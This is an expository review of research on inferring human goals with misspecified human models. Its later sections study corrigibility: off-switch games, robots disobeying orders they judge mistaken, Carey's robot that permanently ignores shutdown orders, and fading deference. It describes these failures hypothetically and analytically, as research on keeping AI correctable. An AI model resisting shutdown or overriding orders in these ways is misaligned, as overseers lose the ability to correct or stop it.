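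In "Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents", Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a robot needs "normative assumptions" to infer people's goals. These are assumptions about what people are likely to want or what counts as roughly rational, and they have to come from somewhere other than observed behaviour. People must already share some of them, because they often agree about what someone else is trying to do.

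This problem is called non-identifiability, and it differs from misspecification. When a goal is not identifiable, the hypothesis class may contain the true hypothesis, but other hypotheses assign the same probability to everything the person could do. If the prior odds between two such hypotheses are three to one, they are still three to one after a million observations.

The forum post *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* compares this to having two physical theories that always make the same predictions. Either theory works equally well for prediction, so nobody needs to choose between them. But an assistant has to choose between a goal and its opposite, because it acts on the one it chooses and the two call for opposite actions.

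Trying to fix one of these problems tends to make the other worse. A robot that assumes people are Boltzmann-rational can infer a goal from their behaviour, but the assumption may be false. If the robot instead considers every possible planner, the true one is included, but no amount of behaviour can show which planner and goal are correct.

### Which errors are harmless

Most designers accept some misspecification and choose a simple human model. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out which errors in such models are tolerable. They assume that the robot has unlimited data and so knows the person's policy, meaning the probability of each action in each state. The robot then finds a reward function that would produce this policy under its human model. They ask whether this reward function ranks all possible policies the same way as the true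 one, or at least has the same best policies.

Skalse and Abate apply these tests to three models. The first, optimality, assumes that people never make mistakes. The second is Boltzmann rationality. The third, maximum causal entropy, describes people who value randomness in their own behaviour as well as reward, and who therefore tend to avoid plans that a small slip would ruin. Skalse and Abate give the example of a traveller who takes a direct train rather than risk missing a connection on a slightly faster route.

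| Assumed model | Errors that preserve the full ranking | Errors that preserve the best policies |
|---|---|---|
| Optimality | None | None |
| Boltzmann rationality | A wrong β | Any, as long as the person takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often |
| Maximum causal entropy | A wrong weight on randomness | A wrong weight on randomness, and others that have no simple description |

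A robot that assumes optimality treats everything the person does as the best choice, so any mistake by the person misleads it. A robot that assumes Boltzmann rationality tolerates mistakes better, because it infers the best action from the one the person takes most often. It infers the rest of the ranking from the exact frequencies. In the example with a varying β, the person still favours the better option in both situations, so the robot correctly learns to choose A over C and B over C, but it gets the comparison between A and B wrong. Short-sightedness misleads this robot more, because it can change which action the person takes most often.

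The Boltzmann model can also reproduce any policy that gives every action a nonzero probability, as long as the robot can attribute any reward function to the person. The robot can therefore predict the person's behaviour perfectly and still be wrong about the goal. In the coin example from the previous section, by contrast, the learner came to believe a hypothesis that fitted the data badly.

### Why a tiny error can be enough

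The model's discount factor and transition function also have to be exactly right. The discount factor is the number by which each step of delay multiplies a reward, and the transition function gives the probability that an action leads to each possible next state. In 2023, Skalse and Abate proved that any error in either can change which policies are best. They expected a small error to have a small effect, but left the question open.

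A year later, Skalse and Abate (2024) proved in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that this is not guaranteed. They measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, where both rank all policies identically, to 1, where they rank them in opposite order. Most pairs are about 0.5 apart. If the discount factor or transition function is even slightly wrong, the inferred reward function is not guaranteed to be less than 0.5 from the true one, so the robot could do about as badly as if it had picked a reward function at random.

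They explain the result with a three-state example. A person can go straight to a destination or detour through a stop. Suppose that going straight is worth 0 and that the detour brings a reward of 1 on its first leg and nothing on its second. The person's discount factor is 0.95, but the robot assumes 0.94. The robot can explain the person's behaviour equally well with the true rewards or with a reward of 189 on the first leg and −200 on the second, because under its assumption both make the detour worth 1 (189 − 0.94 × 200 = 1). At the person's real discount factor, the second set of rewards makes the detour worth 189 − 0.95 × 200 = −1, which is worse than going straight.

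In general, the robot can add $\gamma_1 x$ to the first reward and subtract $x$ from the second without changing its predictions, where $\gamma_1$ is the discount factor it assumes. If the true factor is $\gamma_2$, the value of the detour changes by $(\gamma_1-\gamma_2)\,x$. Even if the two factors are very close, a large enough $x$ reverses the ranking.

Errors in the transition function have the same effect. If a robot thinks that an action succeeds half the time, it cannot tell whether the action has no consequences or brings 1,000 on success and −1,000 on failure. If the action really succeeds 51% of the time, it is worth 20 on average in the second case.

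Skalse and Abate also prove that if behaviour varies continuously with reward, as in the Boltzmann and maximum-entropy models, an arbitrarily small change in the observed policy can almost completely reverse the inferred ranking. For example, at a β of 1, a person who values A 0.01 more than B picks A 50.25% of the time, and one who values it 0.01 less picks it 49.75% of the time, so a change of half a percentage point can reverse the inferred preference.

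### From the worst case to typical cases

These are worst-case results. As Skalse and Abate acknowledge, a model fails their test if even one pair of reward functions violates it, although it might work well for most other pairs. How much this matters depends on the kind of error.

A wrong discount factor or transition function can distort the inferred goal even when the true goal isn't unusual. Skalse and Abate show that every reward function has a counterpart that the robot can't distinguish from it but that ranks policies very differently once either one changes. They also argue that how the robot chooses among indistinguishable reward functions makes little difference, because some possible true goals will always be far from its choice.

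However, these reward functions all have the same likelihood, so a Bayesian robot weights them by its prior. In the detour example, suppose the robot has learned that the detour is worth 1 more than going straight, and its prior for the reward on each leg is an independent bell curve centred on zero. With a standard deviation of 10, the posterior puts practically no weight on rewards that would reverse the ranking at the person's real discount factor. That weight rises to about 8% with a standard deviation of 100, and to about 45% with a standard deviation of 1,000. A small error in the discount factor therefore tends to have a small effect when the robot has good reason to expect modest rewards.

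Some decisions involve large positive and negative rewards that nearly cancel out. Saving for retirement, having surgery and studying for a degree all require a large sacrifice now for a later benefit that may be only slightly larger. A robot that is wrong about how someone discounts the future could easily misjudge what they want in such cases, though the risk would be much lower when choosing their lunch.

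The result about small changes in behaviour is less alarming. Skalse and Abate concede that their proof uses reward functions very close to zero, which few people are likely to have. They had shown earlier that excluding small reward functions doesn't solve the problem, because a reward function can be large and still give almost equal value to every option. But they measure losses relative to what is at stake, and a person who is almost indifferent loses little from a reversed ranking. The danger is greater with someone who has strong preferences but chooses very noisily. With a β of 0.01, a person who values A a full unit more than B picks A 50.25% of the time. Someone with a β of 1 who values A only 0.01 more than B picks it equally often, but getting the first person's preference backwards does 100 times as much harm.

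Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, obtained a more reassuring guarantee under stronger assumptions. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, that the weights have a known limit, and that the robot knows how each environment works. If the person doesn't behave as the model assumes, for example because β is wrong, the extra loss is at most proportional to how far the person falls short of optimal behaviour. The extra loss is therefore small when the person is only slightly irrational, but the guarantee is weak for someone with a strong and consistent bias.

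Their setting also addresses a difficulty that arises even when the human model is correct. An assistant may be faster or stronger than the person it learns from, so its actions have different effects. Skalse and Abate prove that none of the three standard models guarantees a good ranking of policies when the transition function changes. Earlier work had found that watching an expert in as few as two sufficiently different environments can resolve the ambiguity about the reward. Villin and colleagues let the robot choose the environments in which it watches the expert, and in their experiments it needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than other methods to learn an equally transferable reward.

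## What experiments with wrong human models found

Skalse and Abate's theorems establish how badly a wrong human model can mislead a robot. Researchers run experiments to find out how badly it usually does. They give a simulated person a known goal and a known way of choosing, have a robot infer the goal using a different human model, and measure the error. They mostly use simulated people because they cannot observe a real person's goal directly. Chan, Critch and Dragan point out in *Human irrationality* that experimenters who asked people for their goals would have to interpret the answers using their own assumptions about human bias, and would not notice if those assumptions were wrong.

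### The wrong list of options

A robot can misread a person's choice if it is wrong about what else they could have chosen. For example, it may conclude that someone prefers tea when they chose it only because the coffee machine was broken. In *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020) tested how much harm such mistakes do.

The experiments used four grid worlds of 20 by 20 squares, with patches of lava and a goal in the far corner. The robot knew how much the goal was worth but not how much the person minded lava or extra steps. A simulated person picked the best route from their own list of options. The robot assumed that the person was Boltzmann-rational and was choosing from a different list. It used the person's choice to update its beliefs, then planned its own route. Performance was measured by regret, the reward the robot lost compared with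 a robot that knew the person's real options. Regret is negative when the mistake happens to help.

| The robot's list of options | Could the person take the best route? | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves out some of the person's options | Yes | 0.04 |
| Adds options the person lacks | Yes | −0.04 |
| Does both | Yes | −0.001 |
| Adds options the person lacks | No | 0.23 |
| Does both | No | 2.06 |

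The median regret was zero in every row, because the mistake usually shifted the robot's beliefs too little to change its route. The first two rows are mirror images. Freedman and colleagues proved that if the person would make the same choice from either list, and each list is as likely to be the person's as the robot's, the average regret is exactly zero, because swapping the lists turns every loss into an equal gain. The losses and gains don't cancel this way if a designer's mistakes all run in one direction.

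In the last row, the robot can infer the opposite of the person's real preferences. For example, a person may have only two routes, both long and full of lava, and take the slightly better one. If the robot's list contains that route and several shorter, safer ones, but not the person's other route, the robot sees the person choose the worst route on its list and concludes that they like lava and long routes. The average regret of 2.06 comes from just 24 runs, and a single run with a regret of 24.7 accounts for half of it, so the experiment is much better evidence of how severe this error can be than of how common it is.

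Freedman and colleagues suggest giving the robot a list that is too long rather than too short, which makes this reversal less likely. This reduces the damage but doesn't eliminate it, since the robot that misjudged the tea drinker also had too long a list. They also tested one realistic bias, in which the person considered only routes that end at the goal, but the robot thought the person had also rejected a lava-free route that ends elsewhere. The regret in that case was 0.67.

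### Mistaking ordinary behaviour for teaching

Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, asked whether it is worse to mistake a person who is simply acting for one who is teaching, or the reverse. In their example, a robot watches a person cross a park to work out whether walking on the grass is fine. If it is, a person who is simply acting walks on the grass half the time, while a person who is teaching always does, to show the robot that it is fine.

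Suppose the robot thinks there is a 50% chance that the grass is off limits, then sees the person take the pavement. If it expects ordinary behaviour, it becomes 67% sure that the grass is off limits. If it expects teaching, it becomes certain, because a teacher would have used the grass if it were allowed. But when the grass is allowed, a person who isn't teaching will still take the pavement half the time, and the robot that expects teaching will then be wrongly certain that the grass is off limits.

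Milli and Dragan proved that the asymmetry holds in any game where the person and the robot share a payoff. Their proof starts with a person who is simply acting and a robot that expects this. The payoff can't fall if the person starts teaching, because teaching is by definition at least as good a response to that robot. If instead the robot starts expecting teaching while the person still simply acts, the payoff can't rise, because the robot was already responding to that person as well as possible.

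Milli and Dragan then used recordings that Ho and colleagues had made of 60 people moving through a coloured grid. Reaching the goal earned 10 points, and each of three tile colours was either safe or carried a 2-point penalty, so there were eight possible reward functions. One group earned points only for their own moves, while the other knew that a learner would watch them and also earned whatever the learner scored. Milli and Dragan counted how often the robot's best guess was the true reward function.

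As the proof predicts, the robot that expected teaching did worse with people who were simply acting than the other robot did with people who were teaching. More surprisingly, it also did slightly worse than the other robot with people who were trying to teach, although that difference was not statistically significant. One reason is that only 70% of these people behaved more like the teaching model than like the ordinary one. In simulations, this mixture cut the accuracy of the robot that expected teaching by ten percentage points, to 90%, and hardly affected the other robot. That drop alone would still have left it ahead, so people must also have differed from the model in ways that nobody identified.

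A blend of the two models predicted people's moves far better than either one alone, but giving the blend to the robot did not improve its guesses. A model can predict behaviour better than another and still infer goals worse. In Milli and Dragan's example, there are two equally likely goals and three actions. Only people with the first goal take action 1, only people with the second take action 3, and both sometimes take action 2. A model predicts better if it gets the frequency of action 3 right, but this doesn't help a robot, because action 3 reveals the goal however often people take it. The robot needs to know which goal is more likely when someone takes action 2. On the example's nine data points, the model that makes the behaviour four times as probable assigns the correct goals a joint probability of 12.5%, against 14.8% for the other model.

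Lazarski and Fernández Fisac object that a robot that never expects teaching can be impossible to teach. In the block-building task described earlier, once such a robot is more than two-thirds sure that the wrong shape is the goal, no move by the person can stop it from finishing that shape. A robot that expects teaching takes the person's move as a deliberate signal and changes course. They argue that this responsiveness is valuable even if the robot's model of the person is inaccurate. Their disagreement with Milli and Dragan is partly about what to measure. Milli and Dragan score what a robot concludes from a finished demonstration, whereas Lazarski and Fernández Fisac care whether a person who is still present can change what the robot does.

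### When irrational behaviour reveals more

A person's irrationality can help a robot learn what they want, if the robot has a correct model of it. Chan and colleagues simulated a driver merging between two cars while trying to hold a target speed. The robot had to infer which of four possible weights the driver put on speed. A driver who plans seven steps ahead merges in much the same way whatever the weight, so after watching, the robot typically still gives the true weight its starting probability of 25%. A driver who plans only three steps ahead leaves the road to overtake if speed matters enough to them and merges otherwise, so the typical probability rises to 50%.

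The same pattern appeared in simulations of 20 small random environments with 64 possible reward functions. The simulations covered eight departures from rationality, including random noise, optimism, short-sightedness and an exaggerated sense of control. Given enough data, seven of the eight, at one or more strengths, let the robot infer the reward better than it could from a perfectly rational person. The exception was a bias that makes people less sensitive to large rewards and more sensitive to losses.

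In those tests the robot had an exact model of the person's bias. When it instead assumed the person was Boltzmann-rational, its inferences could be so poor that it would have done better to ignore the person and keep its prior. The type of bias mattered much less than whether the robot's model included it.

Getting the model roughly right recovered much of the loss. In many cases, a robot that assumed the right kind of bias at the wrong strength did much better than one that assumed Boltzmann rationality. So did a robot that assumed the person discounted the future steeply when they actually ignored everything beyond a few steps. But each simulated person had only one bias, while real people have several at once.

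### How reward error grows with model error

If a roughly correct human model is good enough, improving the model should be worthwhile even if it never becomes perfect. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) looked for conditions that guarantee that a small error in the human model causes only a small error in the inferred reward. They first proved that when actions vary continuously, an arbitrarily small error in the model can produce a reward error, measured in squared distance, more than half as large as the biggest possible one. Their proof assumes a person whose behaviour departs from the model only in tiny intervals around the exact actions the robot happened to observe, which would be a remarkable coincidence.

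Their positive result is a bound. If $\theta^*$ is the true reward parameter, $\tilde\theta$ the inferred one, $\pi^*$ the person's real way of choosing and $\tilde\pi$ the assumed one, then

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\tilde\theta-\theta^*\|^2 \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\;\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\tilde\pi)\big]$$

The right-hand side is the relative entropy between real and assumed behaviour, averaged over the situations the person encounters. The bound requires that a single reward parameter explain the data best and that both $\pi^*$ and $\tilde\pi$ be strongly log-concave in the reward parameter, with $c$ measuring how strongly. Log-concavity roughly means that if raising a reward has made an action less attractive, raising it further can't make the action attractive again. Hong and colleagues found that this natural-sounding condition fails in a nine-square grid where moving up is best when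 the parameter is below 4 or above 6, but not in between.

The bound can also be very loose. For a short-sighted person, Hong and colleagues bound the relative entropy by a multiple of the error in the discount factor. With five actions, rewards of up to 3, and discount factors of 0.97 and 0.98, this bound is 500. In the earlier example, the relative entropy between the fair coin and the hypothesis of 30% heads was only 0.087. The reassurance therefore has to come mainly from their experiments.

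In the first set of experiments, the robot had to infer the value of a distant goal, somewhere between 1 and 4, from the choices of a simulated person who could settle for a nearer reward of 1. The person was either short-sighted or underestimated the 30% chance of slipping in the wrong direction. In the second set, based on the game Lunar Lander, the robot had to infer the position of the landing pad from the actions of a pilot who misjudged the engines or was still learning. In both sets, small errors in the human model led to small errors in the inferred reward, which grew less than proportionally to the model errors.

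Hong and colleagues also recorded ten people playing the lander game. The players tended to crash short of the pad because they didn't allow properly for gravity. The researchers trained a neural network to imitate the pooled flights and used it as the true human. They then moved the robot's human model in steps from a near-optimal pilot towards this network, and the reward error fell as the model got closer.

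These results are compatible with Skalse and Abate's detour example, where a slightly wrong discount factor did so much harm because two large unknown rewards nearly cancelled out. Hong and colleagues' robots had to find only one unknown number, within known limits, so no such cancellation was possible. A slightly wrong human model is probably tolerable if the designer has already narrowed the goal down this far, but the experiments are much weaker evidence that it is tolerable when a robot must learn an entire reward function.

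These results also don't conflict with Milli and Dragan's finding about prediction. The bound is an upper limit, and lowering it doesn't guarantee that the quantity it limits will fall. In the lander experiment, the robot's model also moved straight towards the truth, which researchers studying real human behaviour have no way to arrange.

### A larger test: AssistanceZero

*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) compared eight human models in an assistance game with more than $10^{400}$ possible goals. The assistant helps a person build a house in a simplified version of Minecraft, but only the person can see the blueprint. The world is 11 by 10 by 10 blocks, and each position holds one of ten block types, including air. Both players gain a point for every correct placement or removal and lose a point for every incorrect one. The assistant plans its moves using a neural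 network that predicts which block belongs in each position and what the person will do next.

Two of the human models used reinforcement learning, one with PPO and the other with AlphaZero, to learn to build houses for the highest score. The PPO model approximates Boltzmann rationality. Three others were neural networks that learned to imitate five people from recordings. One learned from nine sessions in which the people built alone, another from nine in which an experienced player helped them, and the third from all 18. The last three used piKL, which uses an imitation model to search ahead for moves that are both humanlike and high-scoring.

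| Human model | Error in predicting people's moves | House built after 10 minutes | After 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12.23 | 99% | 100% |
| AlphaZero | 6.85 | 100% | 100% |
| Imitation, solo sessions | 2.11 | 30% | 58% |
| Imitation, helped sessions | 2.13 | 40% | 71% |
| Imitation, all sessions | 1.89 | 41% | 71% |
| piKL, solo sessions | 2.18 | 66% | 82% |
| piKL, helped sessions | 2.25 | 74% | 92% |
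| piKL, all sessions | 1.98 | 75% | 91% |
| Real people | – | 80% | 95% |

The second column is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each move by someone building alone. An error of 1.89 corresponds to a probability of about 1 in 7, and 12.23 to about 1 in 200,000. The two reward-based models build much better than people do and rarely predict people's moves. The imitation models predict individual moves well, but their small mistakes accumulate and they fall far behind real builders. The piKL models predict moves almost as well and build at about the human pace.

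Laidlaw and colleagues then trained one assistant with each human model and tested each assistant with all eight models, for 100 games per pairing. They recorded how much of the house each pair finished and how many blocks the simulated human had to place or break. Assistants trained with piKL models did best overall, and those trained with the PPO and AlphaZero models did worst. The model that imitated all 18 sessions predicted people better than any piKL model did, so the most predictive human model was again not the most useful one.

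Some of piKL's advantage may come from the choice of test partners, since six of the eight derive from the same 18 recordings and three of those six use piKL. The comparison is stronger evidence against the reward-based models than for piKL, because the reward-based models' assistants did badly with partners that resemble people much more closely than the models do.

Laidlaw and colleagues chose the assistant that had trained with the piKL model of all 18 sessions. With that model as its partner, it built about 26% of the house and cut the simulated human's actions from 245 to 179. Sixteen people then each built a house alone, with this assistant, with an assistant that had learned by imitating a human helper, and with an expert human. They needed significantly fewer actions with the first assistant than when building alone. They rated its helpfulness 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the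 imitating assistant and 4.0 for the expert.

An imperfect human model built from 18 sessions with five people produced an assistant that was useful to other people. The assistants based on the other seven human models were not tested with real people, so the ranking of the models rests on simulation. The task also made mistakes easy to correct. Participants were impressed that after they broke one or two misplaced blocks, the assistant often removed the other wrong ones. A misplaced block is easy to see and takes one action to remove, so participants could easily give the assistant plenty of evidence of its mistakes.

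### Language models as simulated users

A conversational assistant needs a model of what people will say. Laidlaw and colleagues propose prompting a language model to play a person with a particular task. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) built a similar assistant in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*. It uses a language model to generate possibilities for what the user might want and to score how well each fits the conversation. The assistant simulates the user's answers to possible questions and asks one only if the expected improvement outweighs the downside of asking.

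Nguyen-Hien and colleagues deliberately gave the assistant a user model that differed from the simulated user. On household planning tasks, the assistant still satisfied 56–59% of the user's preferences. Another assistant, trained specifically to ask clarifying questions, satisfied 44% and asked roughly five times as many questions.

This is encouraging, but the error in the user model may have been mild. A prompted language model also played the user in the test, and the two could easily share unrealistic habits. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) documents some of these habits. Language models trained as assistants often fail to end a conversation when playing a user, and they are too accommodating when it drifts, whereas real users stick to what they want. Using a larger model doesn't fix this, as GPT-4o beat the smaller GPT-4o-mini on only two of six measures of realism. Models trained specifically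 to imitate users stayed in the role much better.

Tests with real users are still small. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) points out that UserRL, an earlier project that trained assistants on simulated users, tested its assistant on only five people, using a simplified procedure.

Another approach is to make people fit the model. The experiments in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) trained people to compare behaviours by regret, meaning how far each falls short of the best possible. A learning algorithm then inferred reward functions from their preferences in a different task, and these led to near-optimal behaviour more often than reward functions inferred from an untrained group's preferences. Yet the trained group's preferences did not fit the regret model significantly better, so predictive fit was again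 a poor guide to the quality of the inferred reward function.

### Why some errors are mild and others severe

The mild errors in these studies are mostly misjudgments of degree, such as how short-sighted someone is or how often they make mistakes. The robot still interprets most of the person's choices in the right direction. The severe errors come from misunderstanding what kind of choice the person is making. If the robot thinks that someone rejected options they never had, or passed up a distant reward they never considered, it can take their choice as strong evidence for the wrong goal. Boltzmann rationality is therefore a risky default, since it treats all mistakes as noise and can't represent a bias that pushes consistently in one direction.

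The experiments probably understate the difficulty of learning what people really want. In the grid, driving, lander and building tasks, the true goal was always among the robot's hypotheses, so only the human model was wrong. The experimenters also gave participants their goals, as a points system, a landing pad or a blueprint. This let them check the robot's answer, but it meant they didn't test people who are unsure what they want, want incompatible things, or change their minds while the robot is helping.

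## When a wrong human model stops the assistant from deferring

People in the Minecraft experiment could correct the assistant by breaking a misplaced block. Correction works only if the machine accepts it, and a machine with a fixed goal has a reason to resist, since it can't achieve the goal if someone switches it off. Assistance games try to remove that reason by making the machine unsure of the goal. Whether this succeeds depends on how the machine models the person who can switch it off.

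### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) reduces the problem to a single decision. A robot is considering an action that is worth $U$ to a person. Only the person knows $U$, but the robot wants whatever is best for the person. The robot can act at once, switch itself off (worth 0), or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the person either lets it go ahead or switches it off.

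If the person always chooses correctly, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, because the person allows the action when $U$ is positive and blocks it when $U$ is negative. Waiting is strictly better whenever the robot thinks $U$ could be either positive or negative, even if it is highly confident that the action is good. Waiting helps because the person's choice carries information about $U$. Lightning would switch the robot off at random, so the robot has no such reason to leave itself exposed to it.

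Suppose the action is worth +1 with probability 0.9 and −1 with probability 0.1. Acting at once is worth 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, and waiting for a person who never errs is worth 0.9. But suppose the robot believes that the person chooses wrongly 20% of the time. It then expects the person to allow 80% of good actions and 20% of bad ones, so waiting is worth 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.70, and the robot acts. If the person in fact never errs, acting is worth 0.1 less on average than waiting, and one time in ten the robot does harm that the person would have prevented.

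More generally, if the action is good with probability $p$, which is above one half, and the person errs with probability $e$, waiting is worth

$$p(1-e)-(1-p)e=p-e$$

and acting is worth $2p-1$. The robot therefore waits only if $e$ is less than $1-p$, meaning that it thinks the person is less likely to be wrong than it is. In this example, a Boltzmann-rational person errs 10% of the time at a β of 2.2 and 20% of the time at a β of 1.4. A wrong β leaves the inferred ranking of options intact, as Skalse and Abate proved, but it can decide whether the robot waits.

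A robot can also trust the person too much. If the person errs 20% of the time but the robot thinks they never err, it waits, expecting an average payoff of 0.9 but getting 0.7. Acting would have been worth 0.8, so the average loss is again 0.1. But the person can still stop this robot, which helps if its other beliefs are wrong too. If the action is actually harmful half the time, acting at once is worth 0 on average, while waiting for the same person is worth 0.3.

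But deferring isn't always right. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where the car shouldn't give the toddler an off switch. Designers also can't simply make the robot as uncertain as possible. In simulations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Strengthening its incentive to wait made it less useful, and its usefulness fell more sharply when it had more actions to choose from.

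### Orders that no goal could justify

Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, studied a robot that receives a series of orders, infers the person's goal from them and decides each time whether to obey. If its model is correct, the best such robot does at least as well on average as one that always obeys. If the person sometimes gives bad orders, it does better, and all of the gain comes from disobeying. As the robot learns, it obeys less often, until it follows only the orders that really are best.

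A wrong model can turn this gain into a loss. A robot that uses the full posterior weighs the orders against its prior, so a wrong β can change what it does. A wrong β doesn't change the actions of a robot that acts on the single goal that best fits the orders. Milli and colleagues take this as a reason to prefer the second robot, although it is cruder.

Leaving out something the person cares about is more dangerous. In the earlier example, the driver avoids a school, but the robot considers only time and fuel. Suppose three roads take 10, 20 and 30 minutes and use fuel in proportion, and the driver orders the robot to take the 20-minute one. No weighting of time and fuel makes the middle road the best, because any weighting that ranks it above one of the other roads ranks the remaining road higher still. The robot therefore treats the order as a mistake and disobeys, whatever it has learned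 about the driver.

In simulations with ten possible actions and ten features that mattered to the person, robots whose models left out some of those features disobeyed too often and could do worse than a robot that always obeyed. Robots whose models included extra, irrelevant features obeyed more often than robots with the correct list, because a longer list gives the robot more ways to make sense of an order. They eventually gained as much from acting independently as robots with the correct list did.

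Milli and colleagues also proposed a check for missing features. The robot obeys its first ten orders regardless, and for each one it works out whether it would have obeyed if it had received no other orders. A robot that acts on the best-fitting goal should find that it would have obeyed almost every time, because it follows a first order whenever any goal on its list would justify that order. If it finds too many orders it would have disobeyed, its list is probably incomplete, and it obeys all later orders. In the simulations, a robot with this check did better than one without it when features were missing, and just as well when none were.

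The check can miss other errors. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a robot whose software treats a good action and a bad one as the same action, and always performs the bad one. The person keeps choosing the good action, and as far as the robot can tell, it predicts every choice correctly. It passes the check, stops deferring and performs the bad action from then on. If the good action is shutting down, the robot may ignore shutdown orders permanently.

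### A robot that ignores its off switch

Carey's main examples involve a programming error. A risky action is worth 2 or −50 to the person, with equal probability, and a safe action is worth 1. The person knows which value is correct. In 90% of cases the robot has the right reward function, but in 10% a sign error gives it a reward function in which the risky action is worth 2 or 54. The faulty robot takes the risky action whatever the person orders. The person then loses 50 in 5% of cases, an average loss of 2.5 across all cases, which is more than they can gain in all the other cases combined.

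The person's orders can't help, because the safe action is the wrong choice under both of the faulty robot's hypotheses. The robot therefore interprets an order to take that action as a mistake, equally unlikely under each hypothesis, and learns nothing from it. Carey then adds an off switch that works only in certain states and tries several ways of making the robot respect it.

| Arrangement | Best average result for the person |
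|---|---|
| The robot decides whether to obey the switch | A loss |
| The robot's code forces it to obey | A gain of 0.9 |
| The code forces it to obey, but it can avoid the states where the switch works | A loss |
| As above, with a large reward for shutting down | Zero, because robots without the fault shut down too |
| As above, but the reward only matches what the robot expects from continuing, and avoiding the switch costs it a little | A gain |
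| The same matching reward, but avoiding the switch benefits it a little | A loss |

The matching reward is Stuart Armstrong's idea of utility indifference. It may fail here if the robot gains even slightly from avoiding the switch, perhaps by reusing the switch's parts or computing power.

These results don't contradict the earlier theorems, which assume that the robot has the correct posterior. In these examples, the robot's human model is accurate, but the rewards it considers possible are misspecified. Carey notes that an erroneous prior would produce the same behaviour and that a wrong discount rate causes related problems.

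Allowing for the error would have solved this problem. Suppose the faulty robot had given a 10% probability to its sign being wrong, and assumed that people give the wrong order one time in 200. The true explanation would have started with a probability of 5%, and a single order to take the safe action would have raised it to 91%, enough to make the robot obey. But a designer would have to anticipate every error that could matter, and Carey points out that exact Bayesian reasoning over all possible worlds and values is intractable. He recommends a small shutdown module that is simple enough to verify and works even if the rest of the system is wrong. The robot must also have no incentive to remove it.

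### Deference that fades as the machine learns

Uncertainty gives a machine a reason to defer only while the machine remains uncertain. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* raises this as an objection to using uncertainty about values to keep an AI correctable. If people tell the AI to let them shut it down because they know something about its goal that it doesn't, the AI would often do better to learn what they know by observing them. It would then no longer need to defer. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes the article as a response from MIRI, Eliezer Yudkowsky's organisation, to CHAI, the Berkeley research centre led by Stuart Russell, a co-author of the off-switch paper.

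The mathematics of the off-switch game bears this out. Let $\pi(U)$ be the probability that the person allows an action worth $U$, and let the robot's belief about $U$ be a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that the advantage of waiting over the robot's next best choice is

$$\Delta=\sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)]-|\mu|\,\Pr(\text{correction})$$

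where $\pi'$ measures how strongly the person's choice responds to $U$, and a correction is any choice that overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is the benefit of the person's knowledge, which vanishes as the robot's uncertainty does. The second is what corrections would cost if they were random, and it remains as long as the person might err. If the robot is certain that $U$ is 1 and assumes a β of 1, it expects waiting to cost 0.27.

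Defenders of assistance games can reply that a robot that has learned what the person wants has no need to defer, because it will stop whenever stopping is best for the person. This is a good reply if the robot's model of the person is correct. But if the model is misspecified, a Bayesian learner can become just as certain of something false, and people need an off switch most when the learning has gone wrong.

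For example, a robot might watch a short-sighted person for months, assume that the person is Boltzmann-rational, and become 99.9% sure that they want a plan they would actually hate. The person then orders it to stop. If the robot assumes that people give the wrong order 5% of the time, this order divides the odds in favour of the plan by 19, from 999 to 1 to about 53 to 1. The robot is still 98% sure and carries on. It would need three such orders to change its mind if it treated them as independent evidence, and possibly more if it thought the person was repeating one mistake.

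A robot can also be uncertain about the wrong thing. Astral Codex Ten describes an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humans' favourite colour but isn't sure which colour that is. It has a reason to let people correct its choice of colour, but none to let them stop it making paperclips, because its hypothesis class doesn't include the possibility that they want something other than paperclips.

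*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) gives two further reasons to doubt that an AI would defer. The AI might not value learning, and even if it does, it might not be certain that it would learn people's actual preferences. The second reason applies even to an AI that hasn't yet become overconfident.

### What the replies assume about the person

One reply, made in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), is that a shutdown order is powerful and credible evidence, so an agent that cares about human preferences will change its beliefs and is unlikely to be indifferent to evading the order. This assumes that the person's order reflects what they want and that the agent interprets it correctly. The robot watching the short-sighted person also cares about their preferences, but under its model the order is probably a mistake.

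*Human Control* (2023) sets out conditions under which an agent in an assistance game is sure to obey. The agent must know everything the person's decision depends on and be able to shut itself down, and the person must never request shutdown when continuing would be better. Few people could meet that last condition, and an agent with a wrong human model may wrongly conclude that a person fails it.

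*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) identifies one way a robot can underestimate someone's reliability. People often have conflicting aims. A traveller may be unable to say whether a cheap, slow train is better than a fast, expensive one. If an experimenter insists on an answer, the traveller may choose differently on different days, which looks like error to a robot that assumes a single scale of value.

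Suppose 40% of a person's recorded choices are toss-ups of this kind, and the person never errs in the rest. A robot that knew their usual preferences but counted half the toss-ups as mistakes would estimate their error rate at 20%. In the off-switch example, it would refuse to wait for the person, even though they never err when one option is clearly better.

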